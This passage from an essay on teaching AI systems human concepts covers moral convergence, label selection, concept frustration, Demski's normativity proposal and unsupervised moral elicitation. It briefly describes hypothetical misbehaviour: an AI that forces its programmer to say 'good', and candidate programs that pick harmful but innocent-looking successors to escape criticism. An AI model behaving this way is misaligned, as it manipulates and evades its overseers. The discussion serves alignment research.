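Gabriel Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found a natural concept of good, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. He argues that if morality were like computing integrals, we would by now have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems. davidad responds that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and points to progress such as the rule of law and animal welfare. Alfour still thinks our long failure to settle moral questions is substantial evidence against a single underlying concept.

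Readers of both debates raised other doubts. One pointed out that human moral instincts evolved in primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so human cultures might converge on a concept of "good" that intelligent social insects would not share. Another answered that instincts are not concepts, since people understand both complete selfishness and complete altruism without being disposed to either. A reader of *Dialogue* suggested that a model may have learned only what the dominant school of thought in its training data calls good, and reported that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek moralised more about drug use in Russian than in other languages. A model with one natural concept of good should give the same answer in every language, unless the facts about drug users differ between countries.

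The two sides expect different things. davidad predicts that by 2032 much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved, though not everyone will know it yet. Alfour would be impressed by accepted solutions to disputes such as euthanasia, or by reliable ways to solve coordination problems, but expects models' failures to become subtler as they get better at satisfying human judges. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* implies a different test. If "good" is natural, a model's version of it should survive changes in design and training, and people should still approve of the results when a powerful system optimises for it. If models and people agree only because they share so much data, their concepts should diverge under such optimisation, as the image classifiers' did.

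At present, agreement among language models about what is good is weak evidence, since they learned from much of the same human writing. Models and their users don't agree independently either. davidad's confidence grew partly through long conversations with models, and he acknowledges that this should make some people suspicious. Alfour warns that people who spend thousands of hours with a model absorb its associations and tastes without noticing. davidad wants some people to stay uninfluenced by language models so they can help judge the models' idea of good. Without such people, a consensus on euthanasia in 2032, for example, would be hard to interpret, because everyone might have reached it by talking to the same few models.

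## What is human judgement still needed for?

Before any of the criteria discussed so far can pick out a concept, somebody has to make a decision that the criterion doesn't cover. In the mushroom example, that decision always determines the result.

| Criterion | What people choose first | Choice that favours "red" | Choice that favours "contains the toxin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | The data to compress | The labels | The record of who fell ill |
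| Effects of interventions | The outcome to predict | The label a mushroom gets | Whether its eater falls ill |
| Coherence with a model's knowledge | The question to ask | What would people call it? | Does it contain the toxin? |
| Convergence of learners | The observations to explain | Two people's labels | Two people's illnesses |

A learner might make these choices itself by working out what people are trying to achieve. Readers debated this idea in response to Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a forum post about giving AI systems concepts similar to ours, and one reader, jacob_cannell, proposed searching for the goal that best explains people's actions. But actions, like labels, can fit more than one goal. Someone who eats brown mushrooms and refuses red ones may want to avoid poison or may just dislike red food.

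Seeing the same person rush to hospital would help settle that case. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond example, doubted that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation would be enough to identify their goal. The simplest accurate model of a person describes many particular habits of thought, not a goal plus random errors. A learner that has to specify a goal could choose a rule that rewards whatever the person was going to do anyway. That rule would count eating a toxic brown mushroom as a success for the mushroom eater.

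### Labels that select a concept

People can make the choice with very few labels if the learner already has the right concept. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates. A label for a case on which the candidates are evenly split rules out half of them, so ten such labels are enough. If people label randomly chosen cases instead, they need about 94 labels to be 95% confident that no remaining candidate differs from the right one on more than 10% of cases, because 1,000 × 0.9⁹⁴ is about 0.05. In both cases, the labels select a concept whose content the learner has already worked out. Wen and colleagues' search for "mentions the sun" had no labels to make that selection.

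Pointing fails if the right concept is not among the candidates, or if a wrong one gives the same answers in every labelled case. "What the labeller says", the concept that the human simulator uses in the diamond example, is always available as such a wrong candidate. Houshalter, a reader of Sotala's post, asked what would stop an AI from learning that "good" means whatever its programmer calls good, and then forcing the programmer to say "good". Another reader, Kyre, answered that the training data would include videos of torture labelled "bad", and that with enough varied examples the wrong concepts would become extremely contrived.

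However, the labeller did call those videos bad, so they fit the concept "what the labeller says" perfectly. Any label for a video of a programmer saying "good" under threat would fit it too, so people have to exclude this concept in some other way.

### What similarity judgements add

The effect of a label also depends on how the learner groups things. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits. If somebody labels a single lizard "animal" for that network, it may well classify some fruits as animals too.

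Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have trained vision models to group things more as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, an earlier version of the work published in *Nature* in November 2025. An existing dataset called THINGS contains millions of odd-one-out choices made by people, but only a few thousand images. Large models trained directly on so few images overfit and forget much of what they had already learned.

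The researchers therefore left a strong model unchanged and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices. The adapted model, which served as the teacher, matched people on 61.7% of the test triplets. People disagree too often for any model to exceed about 67%. The teacher then made millions of choices about a million other images, and the researchers trained other models to match its probabilities. They tested these models on a new set of human choices, on which guessing would score 33%.

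| Images to compare | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

Models could exceed the human figure in the first row because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's.

The training also helped with tasks that did not involve similarity. When the models classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate on pictures of pets. Accuracy also rose when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

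People's judgements evidently contained useful structure that ordinary training had missed, and adding it helped the models identify the intended concept from a single label. But the tests used categories such as birds, flowers and pets, where grouping things as people do is likely to help. If people compared mushrooms by colour, the same training could make the models represent toxic and harmless brown mushrooms more similarly, so that it would be harder to learn which are toxic. The training also made the models more similar to one another, so their agreement afterwards is weaker evidence that a concept is right.

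### When the known concepts do not fit together

People's concepts can also be incomplete, and *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proposes a way to detect this. Its example is someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but a traveller who dives into the ocean can get closer to both. The person lacks the concept of depth, so the two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other.

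The researchers study concept bottleneck models, which estimate a few concepts that people have named and then predict an answer from those alone. They compare the named concepts with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a pretrained model's activations. Let s₁₂ be the similarity between two named concepts, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let s₁₃ and s₂₃ be their similarities to an unnamed feature. The three are frustrated if

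s₁₂ × s₁₃ × s₂₃ < 0

For the diver, all three similarities are negative. Two distances that both shrink with depth should increase and decrease together, but the flat-earther expects them to move in opposite directions. The frustration score for a pair of named concepts is the largest value of |s₁₃ × s₂₃| among the features that frustrate the pair.

Parisini and colleagues measure similarity only along activation directions that affect the prediction, giving most weight to cases where the model is nearly undecided. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the score based on this measure was higher for the round Earth. A score based on ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish the two.

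In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made models restricted to the named concepts less accurate, while unrestricted models did about as well as when the missing concepts reinforced the named ones. For the best possible classifier that uses only the named concepts, the researchers derive a formula that amounts to

accuracy = ½ + arctan(signal / noise) / π

The signal is the part of the answer that the named concepts can predict. If signal and noise are both 1, accuracy is 75%. A correlation with a missing concept can add to the signal or cancel some of it. Adding 0.5 to the signal raises accuracy to 81%, and subtracting 0.5 lowers it to 65%.

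The evidence from real data is weaker. In a collection of 28,000 news headlines, positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but intense sentiment was associated with both. A model trained to detect sarcasm from positive and negative sentiment alone had a higher frustration score than one that also had intensity. A test that involved distinguishing gulls from terns gave a similar result. Both differences only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers had chosen the missing concepts in advance.

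Frustration is also not a logical contradiction, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another if the correlations are weak enough (no stronger than −0.5 if they are equal). A high score is therefore a reason to look for a missing concept, but people still have to work out what the unnamed feature represents and decide whether to adopt it. The score depends on what affects the prediction, so for a model trained on the mushroom labels, it would give little warning about the toxin.

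### Judging an answer and judging a method

Adopting a new concept may require people to revise their old ones. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people's values influence how they do this. If so, this is a problem for the diamond proposal, which aimed to teach an AI human concepts through purely factual questions and leave decisions about values to people.

For example, suppose a machine takes the diamond apart atom by atom and later builds an identical one on the pedestal. An owner who plans to sell it may say the diamond is still there, while one who inherited it from a grandmother may disagree. Both would have given the same answers about ordinary thefts, so the AI could not learn from those answers which way to extend the concept.

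Another reader of *Concept Safety*, orthonormal, argued that the problem in the burrito example also arises for human values, and thought that a superhuman AI's best guess about how those values apply to situations unlike any in its training would almost surely lead to disaster. Sotala replied that if our values don't settle a question, many answers are equally good. That is fair when people are indifferent, but the two diamond owners have definite views that their earlier answers did not reveal.

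In a different reply to orthonormal, a commenter suggested learning what people think about ways of deciding. Someone with no idea whether a strange future would be good may still believe that long reflection is a better way to judge it than a quick reaction. The commenter wanted a mathematical model of cases where people think X but approve of a procedure whose conclusion is not-X.

Bayes' theorem is enough for a small model of this kind. Suppose a villager is 90% sure that a brown mushroom is harmless. The villager also trusts a chemical test to be right 95% of the time for toxic and harmless mushrooms alike, and the test finds the toxin. The odds that the mushroom is harmless start at 9 to 1, and the test result multiplies them by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19:

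9/1 × 1/19 = 9/19

The chance that the mushroom is harmless is now 32%, so by the villager's own standards, the villager should drop the first judgement. If the villager had been 99% sure, the chance would still be 84%, and the villager should keep it. In this model, the procedure overrides people's judgement whenever they trust the procedure more, as long as the two do not tend to go wrong for the same reasons.

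It is hard to decide how far to trust the procedure. If the villager checked a perfect chemical test against the original 1,000 mushroom labels, the two would agree on only 900, so the test would seem 90% reliable. The odds for the brown mushroom would then be even. To endorse a procedure, people therefore need grounds other than its agreement with their first judgements, such as an understanding of the chemistry or a record of who falls ill.

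### Learning how to learn from people

Feedback about methods is central to Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020), the first essay in the series *Pointing at Normativity*. By normativity he means correct behaviour, roughly what people try to convey with the word "should". His main example is language, where children learn to tell correct usage from the many mistakes they hear, even though nobody can give them a complete set of rules. People could also recognise a system that used language better than they do, so correct usage is not just whatever people say.

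Demski assumes that no feedback is perfect. People should be able to say how confident they are in an answer, and a learner should be able to revise its interpretation of a type of feedback. Suppose a learner has treated the mushroom labels as correct until a toxicologist explains that the labellers judged by colour and that one brown mushroom in six is toxic. The learner can then interpret "not poisonous" as "brown" and raise its estimate of the chance that a mushroom with that label is toxic from zero to 17%. It still cannot tell which brown mushrooms are toxic, but the new estimate gives it a reason to investigate.

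Demski also assumes that no loss function is perfect. Engineers can have a system learn its loss function instead of writing one down, but then they need a standard for learning it well, and that standard may be wrong too. He proposes letting people give feedback at every level and having the learner carry lessons from one level to another. For example, a preference for simple explanations can help it learn about mushrooms, labellers and how to learn from labellers.

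People should also be able to criticise how a system reached its answer. They could then reject "what the labeller says" as a way of thinking about "good", even though it predicts every label. Standard Bayesian learning makes poor use of such criticism. Suppose a learner gives 40% probability to "what the labeller says", 40% to "what the labeller writes" and 20% to the right concept. If people rule out "what the labeller says", rescaling the other two raises "what the labeller writes" to 67% and the right concept to only 33%. Demski wants the learner to recognise that the two wrong concepts share a fault. People would also need to see which hypotheses a system is using, which is often impossible at present.

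The essay sketches a system in which candidate programs choose their successors, round after round, until further rounds make no difference. Demski found that the system could not reinterpret earlier feedback, and that harmful programs in the first round could choose innocent-looking but harmful successors and disappear before anyone criticised them. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* compares the sketch with two other proposals and still considers it the most promising, because it lets a system's values both improve and stay open to change.

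One objection is that this only moves imitation up a level, because a system that learns from people's opinions about methods will also learn their mistakes about methods. Jérémy, who reviewed the essay with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, similarly argued that learning what people's feedback really means restates the problem, since no feedback about feedback is perfectly trustworthy either. Another reader doubted that people are good at such abstract judgements, because they often overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case.

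In the discussion of the essay, Demski said he wants a system that nobody knows how to improve, which is a more modest aim than perfection. Anyone who could describe an improvement could tell the system, which would take it into account. This would still be better than label imitation, since people often know that a method is faulty without knowing which of its answers are wrong, as the toxicologist did. But it would not correct a mistake that people make at every level. If everyone believed that colour was the proper test for poison, feedback about methods would only reinforce the labels until somebody noticed which people were falling ill.

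### Moral judgements without labels

For moral concepts, no outside measurement can serve the purpose of the illness record. People can measure how much pain a practice causes but must still judge whether it is wrong. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether a model's own coherence could supply such judgements. They applied ICM, Wen and colleagues' search for labels that predict one another, to four pretrained models with no further training.

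| Test | Before ICM | With ICM | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgements (Norm Bank) | Near chance to about 75% | At least 81% | The judgements of crowdworkers |
| Common-sense morality (ETHICS) | 65% and 67% | 86% and 96% | A consensus of annotators |
| Utilitarian comparisons (ETHICS) | 52% and 49% | 60% and 60% | A consensus of annotators |
| Statements of human rights | 88% | 96% | Affirming the right |

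Each pair of figures is for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the last row averages all four models. Training a model on its own ICM labels worked about as well as training it on human labels, and sometimes slightly better.

These results show that the models can reproduce many common moral judgements without labels, but not that those judgements are right. Norm Bank is explicitly presented as a description of what participants thought, not as a standard for others to follow. ETHICS uses short scenarios judged by annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with ambiguous ones discarded, and longer cases from an online forum where users vote on whether somebody behaved badly. Discarding ambiguous cases does not remove mistakes that nearly all the annotators share, so a perfect moral judge could score lower than a perfect imitator of the annotators.

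The human rights test combines 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Affirming a right always counts as correct, so a system that always answered "true" would make no errors. Identical labels also predict one another very well, so ICM could score highly on this test without understanding human rights.

All the models did better when the statements said that people "should have" a right instead of "have" it. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. But the models may also have treated the "have" statements as claims about current law, and some countries do deny some of these rights to some groups. In that case, some of the answers counted as errors were correct about the law.

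The utilitarian comparisons can also involve weighing one person's pleasure against another's. One item compares how pleasant two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother were. He giggles throughout the first and naps without whining after the second, so the answer may depend on whose pleasure counts. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* discusses an argument by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms that different people's pleasures have no common unit. If Bob rates a cookie at 3.5 and Alice rates it at 1, they may be using different scales, so the numbers do not show who would enjoy it more. Narens and Skyrms treat the decision about who gets the cookie as a convention that could have been different. Even if a model predicted that convention perfectly, people would still have to decide whether it was fair.

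When a model's answer to a moral question differs from its annotators' answers, people can reconsider the question with more time, better arguments and testimony from those affected. If they change their minds and still agree with the model's answer years later, that is some evidence that the model learned the better concept. It is weaker evidence than a record of who fell ill would be for a model that predicts illness, because the model's answer may have persuaded people even if it was wrong.
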